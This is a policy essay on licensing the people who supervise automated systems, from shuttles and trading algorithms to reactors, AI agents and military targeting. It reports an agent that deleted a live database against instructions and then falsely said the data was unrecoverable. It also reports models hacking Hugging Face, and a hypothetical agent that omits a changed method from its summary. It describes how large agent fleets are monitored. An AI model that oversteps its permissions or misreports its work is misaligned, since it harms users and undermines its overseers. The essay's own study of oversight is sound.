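The German digital industry association Bitkom also objects to the degree requirement. Its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) argues that a general degree is not sufficient evidence that someone can work safely with a particular driving system, and that requiring one keeps out capable staff without measurably improving safety. Bitkom's members would save money if the requirement were dropped, but the objection is reasonable. An aerospace engineer may never have dealt with a stuck automated bus, while a tram dispatcher has years of experience with blocked streets. The provision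 for assistants partly answers the objection, since the dispatcher could do much of the work under the engineer's name.

German experience does not yet show whether the degree matters. Kellerhoff's *9 Jahre Testmodus* (2026) reports that Germany has been testing self-driving buses for nine years without moving to regular service, and that two former showcase projects have ended. The tests also provide little evidence about remote supervision, because the ordinance requires a technical supervisor on site during them. The ordinance appears to be under evaluation, but TÜV-Verband's *Evaluierung der AFGBV* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, describes a project that uses simulation to check how the vehicles drive, not how well people supervise them.

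### Registering the people behind trading algorithms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American broker-dealers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 30 January 2017, it has required people at these firms to pass the Series 57 exam and register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares or similar securities, or if they supervise that work from day to day.

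FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* explains who must register. If a head trader designs a strategy and a lead developer directs the programmers who build it, both must register. A junior programmer on the team normally doesn't have to. A firm that buys a finished algorithm doesn't have to register the outside designers, but the employee who monitors the algorithm's performance must be a registered trader. If armed forces adopted the same rule, the developer who set the threshold for a "probable" weapons store might need a credential, and a qualified person would still have to monitor software bought from a contractor.

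The rule covers only systems that generate or route orders. Software that recommends investments but can't send an order to the market is exempt. The same distinction would cover a weapon that fires on its own but not software that only proposes targets to an officer. This makes more sense in trading than in targeting, where a person who spends 20 seconds on each recommendation and accepts nearly all of them may add little to the software's output.

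The definition of a "significant modification" has a similar gap. Changing the index a strategy follows generally counts, because it affects the algorithm's logic, but changing the supplier of its data generally doesn't. The known fault at Minab was an outdated database entry. A credential tied to code changes would not cover the person who maintains the data.

The Series 57 now has 50 scored multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 70 per cent. About four-fifths of it covers trading, and the rest covers record-keeping, trade reporting and settlement. Candidates also take a general exam on the securities industry. FINRA says it wants the responsible people to have "a basic level of familiarity" with their firm's regulatory obligations, and expects their competence to influence the staff under them. National Law Review notes that those who pass must then take continuing education. A trader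 who leaves the industry for two years generally has to qualify again, and FINRA can suspend or bar traders for misconduct.

The exam doesn't test whether a supervisor would notice an algorithm going wrong. In August 2012, more than four years before the rule took effect, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers, and an obsolete program on the eighth began sending unintended orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that referred to the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

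Today's registration rule might not have covered the technician. FINRA says that integrating an algorithm into a firm's systems and testing the connections generally don't count as design or development, so the people who do this don't have to register. A separate SEC rule requires firms to maintain automatic limits on their orders and procedures for supervising them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under that rule in 2013. The limits could have stopped the orders even if everyone involved had misunderstood what was happening.

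No published study appears to have compared trading errors before and after the 2017 requirement, or linked Series 57 marks to those errors. Such a study would be difficult because exchanges and firms added other safeguards in the same period. The exam may still have improved programmers' knowledge of rules they could easily break without knowing it, such as those against market manipulation. The same reason supports teaching an officer that a clinic treating fighters keeps its protection.

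### Drone fleets and reactor control rooms

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most commercial drone pilots in the United States to hold a remote pilot certificate. To get one, they must pass a 60-question multiple-choice test, but they don't have to take a flight test. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. These drones would fly themselves, and people could give them simple instructions but not steer them.

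Under the proposal, an operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights and intervene when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, but the company would have to make sure that both had suitable knowledge and training, and both would undergo security vetting. A delivery company could have up to 100 drones active under a permit. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which would also require a formal system for managing safety.

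A flight coordinator would still have to notice that a drone was behaving strangely and choose what to do about it, even though much of what pilots learn would be useless to someone who can't steer. The company would decide whether she was able to do this. The FAA could inspect the company's training, but it wouldn't measure her performance itself.

Reactor operators face much stricter requirements. At conventional American nuclear plants, everyone who operates the controls needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Candidates take a written exam and an operating test, part of it on a simulator, where examiners introduce faults and watch how the candidates respond. The licence lasts six years and covers only the plant or units it names. Operators take a further operating test every year and a written exam every two years. They must also work a minimum number of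 shifts each quarter to keep their licences active, much as attack controllers must carry out a set number of attacks.

Licensed operators were in charge during the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators thought there was too much water because of a misleading reading on another instrument, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated criticised their training as inadequate for such emergencies. The NRC later required operating tests on simulators that closely matched the operators' own plants. American reactors now have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than in 1980, but equipment, maintenance and management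 have also improved, so the decline cannot be attributed to licensing.

The NRC's newer framework, Part 53, would relax the licensing of individuals at plants whose safety doesn't depend on anyone acting correctly in an emergency, such as a reactor that could cool itself by natural circulation. A "general licence" would cover everyone who completed the plant's own training and examination programme, so the NRC wouldn't have to examine and license each person. The plant would have to keep its operators proficient and tell the NRC who they were. These details, like those for drones, come from a proposed rule, and the final texts may differ.

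Part 53 sets the licence according to how much safety depends on the supervisor. The German rules partly follow the same reasoning, since a shuttle has to reach a safe state without help, which gives its supervisor time to think. By this standard, an outside authority should individually test the officer in the targeting cell, because if she approves the wrong building, nothing in the weapon's physical design will protect the family inside. A plant's operators can also make a reactor safer by designing it so that nobody has to make quick decisions, and a military force could similarly reduce the need for them by delaying strikes on doubtful targets.

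No safety record yet exists that could show whether the general licence works as well as the individual one. Drone accident rates would also be hard to interpret, because the new rules change the aircraft and the airspace as well as the people.

### Competence without a licence in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of supervisor than any of these regimes. It has special rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to select job applicants and those that banks use to assess people's credit. It doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't apply to the officer's software.

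Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. A degree or an exam isn't enough to meet this requirement, because authority and support depend on the employer. A recruiter who understands the software doesn't satisfy Article 26(2) if her manager won't let her overrule it. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject an output and stop the system.

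But the Act doesn't say how competent a supervisor must be. It prescribes no syllabus, test or certificate, and no authority keeps a register of qualified supervisors. An employer that assigns an incompetent person can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but no authority can disqualify the supervisor. The human resources and banking professionals in the Commission's experiment had relevant experience, so an employer could have argued that they were competent, but their oversight didn't prevent the software's discrimination.

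When a system identifies someone remotely by comparing their face or another physical feature with a database, Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act forbids the organisation to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each reviewer accepts 20 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false match only 4 per cent of the time. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and simply agrees, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Even separate reviewers will tend to make the same mistake if both have the same blurred photograph. EU or national law can set the requirement aside as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

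Article 4 originally required organisations that supply or use any AI system, high-risk or not, to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. This duty took effect in February 2025. It never required a certificate, and under the Commission's guidance an internal record of training was enough.

The 2026 amendments to the Act weakened the duty. The Commission had proposed removing it from companies and instead having the Commission and the member states encourage them to train their staff. The adopted version appears to keep a duty on companies, but to support the development of AI literacy rather than to ensure a sufficient level of it. The difference matters mainly to inspectors, who under the old wording could at least ask whether staff had learned enough. A company might satisfy the new wording by offering a course.

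The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The requirements for competent overseers therefore don't yet bind most employers, and evidence on whether they improve oversight is unlikely before 2029.

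### A qualified person or a responsible company

The table compares the regimes on the first four questions. On the fifth, no regime has published evidence that isolates the effect of the supervisor's qualification on safety.

| Regime | Who is covered | What they need | Who tests them | How they lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German technical supervisor | The person appointed by the vehicle's keeper; separate rules for assistants | Engineering qualification, manufacturer's course, driving licence, clean record | The manufacturer; an authority checks the papers | No expiry date; the authority must revoke the company's permit if she no longer qualifies |
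| US algorithmic trading | Lead designers and developers, and those who supervise them | Series 57 exam, then continuing education | FINRA | Long absence, missed education, suspension or a ban |
| US reactors, individual licence | Everyone who operates the controls | Training, written exam, operating test, medical check | NRC | Expiry after six years, or earlier suspension or revocation |
| US drones, 2025 proposal | Operations supervisors and flight coordinators | Training suited to the job, security vetting | The company | Mainly by the company removing them |
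| EU AI Act | Overseers of high-risk systems | "Necessary" competence, training and authority | Nobody specified | The employer assigns someone else |

Where a credential exists, it mostly certifies knowledge of a particular machine or trade. The shuttle's supervisor learns one vehicle, and the reactor operator learns one plant. The trader's exam covers a good deal of law, but only the law of her trade. Ethics hardly appears. The German reliability check covers past offences, which may reveal something about character, but it doesn't test whether the supervisor can recognise a moral problem.

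One reason may be that regulators settle many of the moral questions before the supervisor starts work. German law requires a driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system to put human life above property, and forbids it to choose between people by characteristics such as age or sex. The supervisor doesn't have to weigh lives when she approves a manoeuvre around a lorry, but the officer supervising a weapon does, because no legislature has fixed how many civilian deaths destroying a weapons store would justify. Civil licensing is therefore a good precedent for testing the officer on the software and the clear rules, but it offers almost no experience of examining the judgement for which she might most need ethical training.

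Besides removing the degree requirement, Bitkom would let a company hold the role of technical supervisor. It cites Britain's "no user in charge" operator, an organisation that takes responsibility for journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is driving. The company could assign one employee to talk to passengers and another to release manoeuvres, and train each for that job. This matches how control rooms work, since a single named supervisor can't work around the clock and probably doesn't buy the screens or decide how many vehicles each employee oversees.

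*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Htin) argues that existing laws require a person to be present but don't ensure that she can oversee the system. If software finds tumours from patterns that no doctor can see, more training won't enable the doctor to check its findings. Htin would require the organisation using the system to design a workable role for the supervisor and train her for the system's failures, much as American railway rules require training on the limits of automatic train control. Developers would have to show that their systems were robust enough to be supervised.

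Htin bases these duties on a test from American negligence law, under which an organisation is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose that training a control room for failures costs €50,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a €20 million accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The training saves an expected €100,000 a year, so a company that refuses to pay for it is negligent even if its supervisors don't need a licence. The reduction in this example is invented, and nobody has measured how much such training reduces the chance of an accident. Htin proposes a central database of AI failures partly to improve estimates of the probability of harm.

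If only the organisation is responsible, the company that pays for the training also decides who is competent. When short of staff, it can lower its standard, and outsiders may not find out until something goes wrong. A supervisor with an independent credential might be harder to replace with someone cheaper, and might refuse an order more confidently. A licensing authority can also stop a careless supervisor from moving to another employer. These advantages are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured them in any of the five regimes.

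Sterz and colleagues describe a proposal from critics of human oversight that would help with either choice. Before an institution relied on people to supervise a system, it would have to produce evidence that they can. For the shuttle, that might mean planting unsafe manoeuvres in a simulator and counting how many the control room's staff released when each person supervised five, ten and twenty vehicles. The authority could then write the largest safe number of vehicles per supervisor into the company's permit, and still test each supervisor individually. In a targeting cell, the same trial would set the number of proposals per officer, which could not be determined by examining the officer alone.

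## What a licence for supervisors of AI agents would have to test

Unlike the supervisor of a driverless shuttle, someone who supervises AI agents may deal with a slow website in the morning and a supplier's contract in the afternoon. On either task, the agent may have taken hundreds of steps before she looks at its work.

### The supervisor's four tasks

Suppose a mail-order pharmacy's website has become slow, and an engineer tells an AI agent to find out why. As its supervisor, she has four things to do:

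- Set the task and the permissions. She can let the agent read the customer database without changing it, or give it a password that allows both.
- Approve risky steps. The agent works alone until it reaches an action that her settings reserve for a person, such as deleting data, spending money or sending files outside the company.
- Read the logs, which record each command and its result.
- Stop the run if it goes wrong, and deal with whatever the agent has left half finished.

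After 140 steps, the agent asks to delete 38,000 duplicate customer records from the live database that the pharmacy is using to fill prescriptions. According to its summary, the duplicates slow down every search, and the deletion worked on a test copy.

The permissions probably matter most, because they still apply when nobody is watching. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin without asking him, although he had told it not to change anything. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data. Read-only access would have made the deletion impossible.

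### How the job differs from weapons control

An officer who approves targets makes the same kind of decision all day, but AI agents work in many fields. A supervisor who is good at judging changes to a website may not know whether a contract clause is dangerous.

The sequences of actions are also longer. If each of the pharmacy agent's steps is right 999 times in 1,000, independently of the others, a run of 140 steps contains at least one mistake about 13 per cent of the time. The supervisor sees a request about the last step, but the mistake may be anywhere in the run. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the median stretch of unsupervised work by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one stretch in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. Research agents can run for much longer. A supervisor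 would need weeks to read all the work of the nine agents described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which spent more than 800 hours between them on a problem in AI safety, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum.

Supervisors often cannot see the harm an action will cause when they approve it. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong customer record while speeding up a pharmacy's website. The website gets faster, so the deletion seems successful. A month later, a pharmacist sends penicillin to someone whose allergy was noted only in the deleted record.

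The engineer's job is easier than the officer's in one respect. She can often try a change on a copy first or keep a backup, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike. Much of her skill therefore lies in making mistakes reversible, so that she doesn't have to catch every one in advance.

### Three kinds of competence

The pharmacy's supervisor needs to know about pharmacies, about the agent and the database, and about the law and ethics of what she is approving. An examiner could use the deletion request to test each of these separately.

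A pharmacist would know that two records with the same name and date of birth may belong to different people. Even if they belong to one person, the older record may hold the only note of an allergy, so the pharmacy should merge the two instead of deleting one. A good database engineer might miss this. To test knowledge of the field, the examiner could show candidates 50 pairs of records and ask which ones the pharmacy could safely merge, which should stay separate, and which need a phone call to the customer. Pharmacists could agree on most of the answers beforehand.

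The examiner could test knowledge of the system by giving the candidate the log. At step 90, the agent stopped comparing addresses because the search for duplicates was taking too long, and counted any two records with the same name and date of birth as duplicates. The summary omits this change. The test copy also held only 2,000 records, none of them linked to a prescription. A competent candidate would find both problems in the time allowed and restore part of the backup to check that it works. She might then tell the agent to mark the duplicates as inactive for a month before anyone deletes them. The examiner would have to include both sound and bad requests.

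Some of the legal questions have clear answers. Pharmacies generally have to keep prescription records for years, and data protection law restricts copying patients' details to a test server. One ethical question is how long the pharmacy should put up with a slow website to avoid a small risk to a few customers. Like the question of how many civilian deaths are proportionate, it has no agreed answer, but an examiner can check whether the candidate has noticed who might get hurt and knows whom to ask.

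Knowledge of the system carries over best between fields, since reading logs and limiting permissions are much the same in a pharmacy and a bank. It also goes out of date fastest, because a new model may make different mistakes. Knowledge of the field barely carries over, so the AI driver's licence, which has a single class for every system, would hardly test it. But many people with this knowledge are already licensed, including pharmacists, doctors and lawyers. A practical scheme could add a short test on agents to those licences. It could also let two people share the approval, with the pharmacist deciding which records the pharmacy can lose and the engineer checking whether the command matches the agent's summary.

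### Which agents a LOAC course is relevant to

A course in the law of armed conflict (LOAC) matters when an agent's actions could harm people or property in a war, as in military cyber operations. It would teach the pharmacy's engineer nothing she needs, and it wouldn't help much with a military agent that orders spare parts.

Suppose an agent has entered an enemy network and asks an officer for permission to shut down a server. The server runs part of an air-defence system, but it may also control the electricity supply to a hospital. The officer has the same three duties as her colleague in the targeting cell: distinction, proportionality and precautions.

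The law is less settled for cyber operations than for missiles. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, treats a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the experts thought that data was not an "object", so deleting a town's civilian records might not count as an attack unless it also led to injury, death or physical damage. Other lawyers disagree. An examiner would therefore have trouble marking a question about deleting a clinic's appointment list, though not one about bombing the clinic.

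An officer who supervises cyber agents would need to pass a practical test on networks and on the agent itself, as well as a test on the law of armed conflict (LOAC). In June 2017 the malicious software NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Anyone who wanted to limit the harm to civilians would have had to know how the software spread.

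### Three times as many changes to review

Software companies already have many qualified people checking the work of AI, so they offer some evidence of what happens when AI produces more than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company, where the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of all pull requests as AI-authored.

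The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. Reviewers commented on about 65 of the 310, compared with 39 of the 100, so they were doing more careful reviewing in total. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

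The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers worked, or perhaps much of the human review had never caught many errors. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools.

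A licence would not have solved this company's problem. The evidence suggests only that each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, not that reviewers had become less competent. If only licence holders could review code, the number of reviewers would have grown even more slowly, and even more changes would have gone through without a person looking at them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a related pattern in open-source AI research and development projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI. For pull requests from "fleet operators", apparently people who direct many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 per cent. But the rate for that category was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before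 such agents were in use, so part of the gap probably reflects who these people are and how they work.

An auditor who only counts recorded reviews cannot tell whether each one was an independent check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which people reviewing an agent's code often steered the agent instead of examining the code themselves.

### Thirty thousand agents at once

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on a much larger operation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 1,000 a day for each agent. Reviewing every decision for 20 seconds would have taken people about 5.6 million hours. That would have required about 30,000 reviewers, one for each agent,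 working six hours a day every day of the month.

Anthropic instead uses software to screen every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about 21,000 actions, or roughly one in 47,000. A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many harmful actions the software missed.

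The people who read those 50 cases may have plenty of time for each, and a licensing exam could test them much as it would test an investigator. The person who sets the monitors has more influence, because her settings determine which 50 cases anyone reads. An examiner could test how well she designs the monitoring, more than how watchful she is, by planting 20 harmful runs among 100,000 ordinary ones and counting how many reach the top 50.

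In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). A licence could have helped only if a supervisor was in a position to notice what the models were doing and stop them.

### Describing the whole job

One way to find out whether anyone is in that position is to write down the supervisor's tools and powers along with her qualifications. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, provide a template for this. An organisation first describes the task, the AI system and the people who use it. It then describes the oversight, including who does it, what they must be able to do, which tools show them a problem, what they may stop or change, and to whom they report. The template separates oversight of single outputs in real time from "systemic"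 oversight of many outputs together and from checks on compliance with rules. For the pharmacy, part of it might look like this:

| Kind of oversight | Person | Tools | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Engineer who receives the request | Full log, complete copy of the database, list of what the agent can reach | Refuse, cut the agent's permissions, stop the run |
| Systemic | Senior engineer who looks at a month of runs | Replays of past runs, counts of refused and reversed changes | Change which steps need approval, take the agent off the database |
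| Compliance | Pharmacist in charge | Record of who approved what, and why | Suspend the agent until the company fixes a breach |

An empty cell signals a problem. For example, if the engineer has the authority to refuse but can see only the agent's summary, she has no good way to decide when to refuse.

Gaube and colleagues also fill in the template for air traffic control, where AI predicts the paths of aircraft and recommends ways to avoid collisions. The controllers are highly trained, and they can override a recommendation or switch off a faulty system immediately. Even so, the template lists heavy workload and unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors as ways that oversight could fail. Supervisors can relieve the workload by splitting a busy sector of airspace in two. Similarly, the pharmacy could let the senior engineer reduce the number of agents running at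 once.

The template's creators tried it in four fields and found it useful for exposing gaps, such as two people in a hiring process who might each leave a problem to the other, but they did not measure whether filling it in reduced errors. They also accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need limits built in before they are switched on.

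### Licensing the AI, the engineers or the auditors

If supervisors can check so little, a government could license the AI system instead. Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025 that a government should license medical AI much as it licenses clinicians. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, an AI system would pass the equivalent of national board examinations and then work under supervision in selected hospitals, like a doctor in residency. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. A board could put the system on probation, require changes or withdraw the licence.

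This has an advantage over examining people. Testing an officer on 1,000 targets takes days, but a computer can put an AI system through thousands of cases overnight, and the result applies to every copy of that version. However, the proposal relies on a fixed list of functions. A board can test how well a system reads scans, but a general agent might read a scan, rewrite a database and negotiate a contract in the same week. The proposal would also rerun the tests every year, but a developer may release several new versions in that time.

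Developers would presumably pay for most of the testing, and hospitals for the trial period and local monitoring. The supervising clinician and her institution would be liable under a restricted licence or for a high-risk function. Liability would move to the developer as the system became more independent.

Another proposal is to license the people who build AI. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma argues that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, and that the profession should set technical standards and police itself. A licensed engineer could refuse to release a dangerous product before any supervisor had to deal with it, and could cite her professional duties if her employer objected. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) sees the appeal of licensing but doubts that it is feasible. One commenter on his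 post pointed out that anyone can download a model made anywhere in the world and run it in private.

The United States has already tried a professional engineering exam in software. The national council that writes engineering licence exams first offered it in 2013 and stopped after April 2019. Only 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings, in a country with more than a million software developers. Most American engineers who work for a company don't need a personal licence, so few developers had a reason to pay the fee and study for the exam. Its end shows that a voluntary credential can disappear if no employer or law requires it, but not that the exam was bad or that a compulsory one would fail. If the law did require one, engineers would have to pay fees and study for months, and employers would probably compensate them for some of this through higher salaries.

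A government could also register the auditors who inspect AI systems. California's bill AB 1405, in its 2025 draft, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits required by state law, and would let people report auditors' misconduct. The government would have far fewer auditors to check than supervisors, and a good auditor could plant errors in an agent's work to test whether supervisors catch them. But enrolling is much easier than passing an examination, and an auditor who visits once a year won't be there to review an agent's request to delete records. The inspected company would also normally pay the auditor's fee, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

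The supervisor or her employer pays for a supervisor's licence, and the developer pays nothing. If the pharmacy's agent tends to leave important changes out of its summaries, its developer could fix the fault once for every customer. If only supervisors were licensed, the developer would have less reason to fix it, and thousands of engineers would each have to learn to check for missing changes.

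## Who grants and withdraws the licence, and who answers for errors

Licensing gives supervisors a reason to be careful only if somebody can detect bad supervision and take the licence away. The pharmacy's engineer and the officer in the targeting cell work largely unobserved, and a careless approval looks the same as a careful one until somebody gets hurt.

### From a careless approval to a lost licence

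To decide whether to withdraw an officer's licence, reviewers need a record of her decisions. For each target, her computer would have to store what was on her screen, which sources she opened, how long she looked, which software version was running and what reason she gave. Without this record, reviewers can't judge her on what she knew at the time and will tend to judge her by how the strike turned out.

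Random checks would catch more careless approvals than reports of dead civilians, because the reports come late and many careless approvals never lead to one. Suppose reviewers re-examine 20 of each officer's approvals every month and open an inquiry if she checked three or more of them badly. A careful officer, who checks 2 per cent of her targets badly, would reach three in fewer than one month in 100. A careless one, who checks 15 per cent badly, would reach it in about six months out of ten. For the 140 licence holders in the earlier example, these checks would take 1,400 hours a month at half an hour per approval. If reviewers, like those officers, do six hours of careful reviewing a day on 220 days a year, each manages 110 hours a month, so the force would need about 13 of them. About one careful officer in 12 would still reach three in at least one month of the year, so reaching three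 shouldn't lead to automatic suspension.

The next step is a hearing, which must establish whether the officer was careless or had more work than anyone could do well. Armed forces already hold similar hearings for pilots. An American flying evaluation board, made up of experienced aviators, hears evidence about a pilot's performance or judgement and recommends whether he should keep flying. He can bring a lawyer and call witnesses. While a targeting officer waited for her hearing, the authority could suspend her if it saw signs of immediate danger in the record. Afterwards it could send her for retraining if she lacked practice, or remove her if she knew how to check and didn't bother. If she had 20 seconds per target, it should let her keep her licence and reduce her workload.

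An authority that punishes every mistake will hear about fewer of them. American aviation addresses this with a confidential reporting scheme run by NASA. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a suspension, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A targeting cell could offer similar protection to people who report near misses.

The authority also needs somebody to record harm to civilians. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database, which would have helped to track incidents in which American forces harmed civilians, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. When the British monitoring group Airwars tried to submit evidence of casualties to Southern Command, which directs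 American strikes on boats in the Caribbean, it learned that the command had no system for handling it. Secrecy can also hide who was responsible. In 2015 an air strike on a car-bomb factory in Iraq set off a munitions depot and killed at least 70 civilians. The public didn't learn until 2019 that the Dutch were responsible, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*.

### Four possible issuers

| Issuer | Expertise | Access to secret records | Independence |
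|---|---|---|---|
| The armed force | Knows the weapons and the job | Full | Weak, since commanders who want strikes may outrank the examiners |
| Defence ministry | Borrows specialists from the forces | Full | Independent of field commanders but not of the minister |
| Professional body | Strong on law and ethics; needs serving members to keep up with the software | Only if the government clears its staff | Potentially strong |
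| International body | Strong on law; knows little about any one country's systems | Almost none | Independent of any single state, but states fund it |

The issuers that know most about the officer's work are also the least independent. One compromise is an office inside the defence system but outside the chain of command. Australia's armed forces have such an office, led by an inspector-general, with access to secret material. In 2020 its inquiry into special forces in Afghanistan reported credible information about 39 unlawful killings, which commanders had failed to uncover for years. The minister appoints the inspector-general, so the office is less independent of the government than it is of military commanders.

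International bodies could set a standard without seeing anyone's secrets. In civil aviation, a United Nations agency sets minimum standards for pilots, each state issues its own licences, and the agency audits the states. The nearest military equivalent, an international contact group on civilian harm that the United States and the Netherlands set up in 2023, is much weaker. It shares good practice but doesn't examine anyone. According to ProPublica, the United States stopped taking part in 2025, and Britain and the Netherlands kept the group going. Andrew Hyde of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, thinks the change could protect the work from swings in American politics. But the group's standards can't protect civilians from American strikes if American forces ignore them.

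### When the employer controls the standard-setters

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He claimed they would be "roadblocks to orders" from the president, according to TAG24's *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*. Federal law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with these lawyers' independent advice, but it doesn't stop a president from replacing them. Hegseth had no power to withdraw their licences to practise law, but he could remove them from their jobs. Similarly, an officer licensed by an independent body to supervise autonomous weapons would keep her licence but lose her supervisory role if her commander moved her to another job.

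Governments are entitled to choose their senior advisers, and a lawyer can be too cautious. Hegseth gave more practical reasons in March 2026, when he ordered a review of the services' legal offices. He said they had become bloated and duplicated each other's work, which kept lawyers from advising commanders in the field. The review also covers ethics oversight and the law of military operations, and considers moving some jobs from uniformed lawyers to civilians, according to the Czech site natoaktual.cz. But the Pentagon has itself assigned lawyers to jobs that don't help commanders in the field. *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) reports on a measure to investigate the use of roughly 600 military lawyers as immigration judges and civilian prosecutors.

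In 2025 Hegseth also disbanded an independent panel of 13 experts that examined the military legal system and reported to Congress, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). The panel he announced in May 2026 reports to him. He says it will cut bureaucracy and improve legal advice and investigations. Ira Rushing, a National Guard lawyer, agrees that much needs improving, such as waits of almost two years to correct a military record. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, objects that Hegseth has offered no evidence that lawyers slow decisions in battle. No published study has measured whether the dismissals changed any strikes. Lawyers were among those who reviewed the school in Minab and missed the error.

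The civilian harm programme is a closer parallel to a licensing authority, because its staff developed standards and sometimes challenged planned strikes. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that in early 2025 Hegseth asked 11 commands to choose between cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington and abolishing the programme. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut, and the other two asked to keep the whole programme. Centcom warned that cuts would lead to more misidentified targets. Hegseth cut far more than 65 per cent, and staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen. Other reports put the number left at fewer than 20 or fewer than 40. Some work part-time, which may explain part of the difference.

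The Army's acting secretary had called the programme redundant. The Pentagon said it was moving the work directly into combat headquarters, according to a Politico report relayed by natoaktual.cz. But Centcom's team shrank to one person, which weakens that justification. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* also reports a defence official's claim that the Maven targeting software offers a "better layer of protection". That is hard to accept after Minab, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence and it didn't.

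Field commanders defended the programme against the minister, even though it could slow their strikes. A licensing authority would therefore need protection from ministers as well as from commanders. A law requiring the authority to exist would not be enough. Congress had required the programme's research and training centre by law, but the centre kept only nine of its 40 staff, and according to Truthout they are not allowed to investigate Minab or other major incidents. The authority would also need its own budget, the power to open cases, and members whom the minister can remove only for a stated cause.

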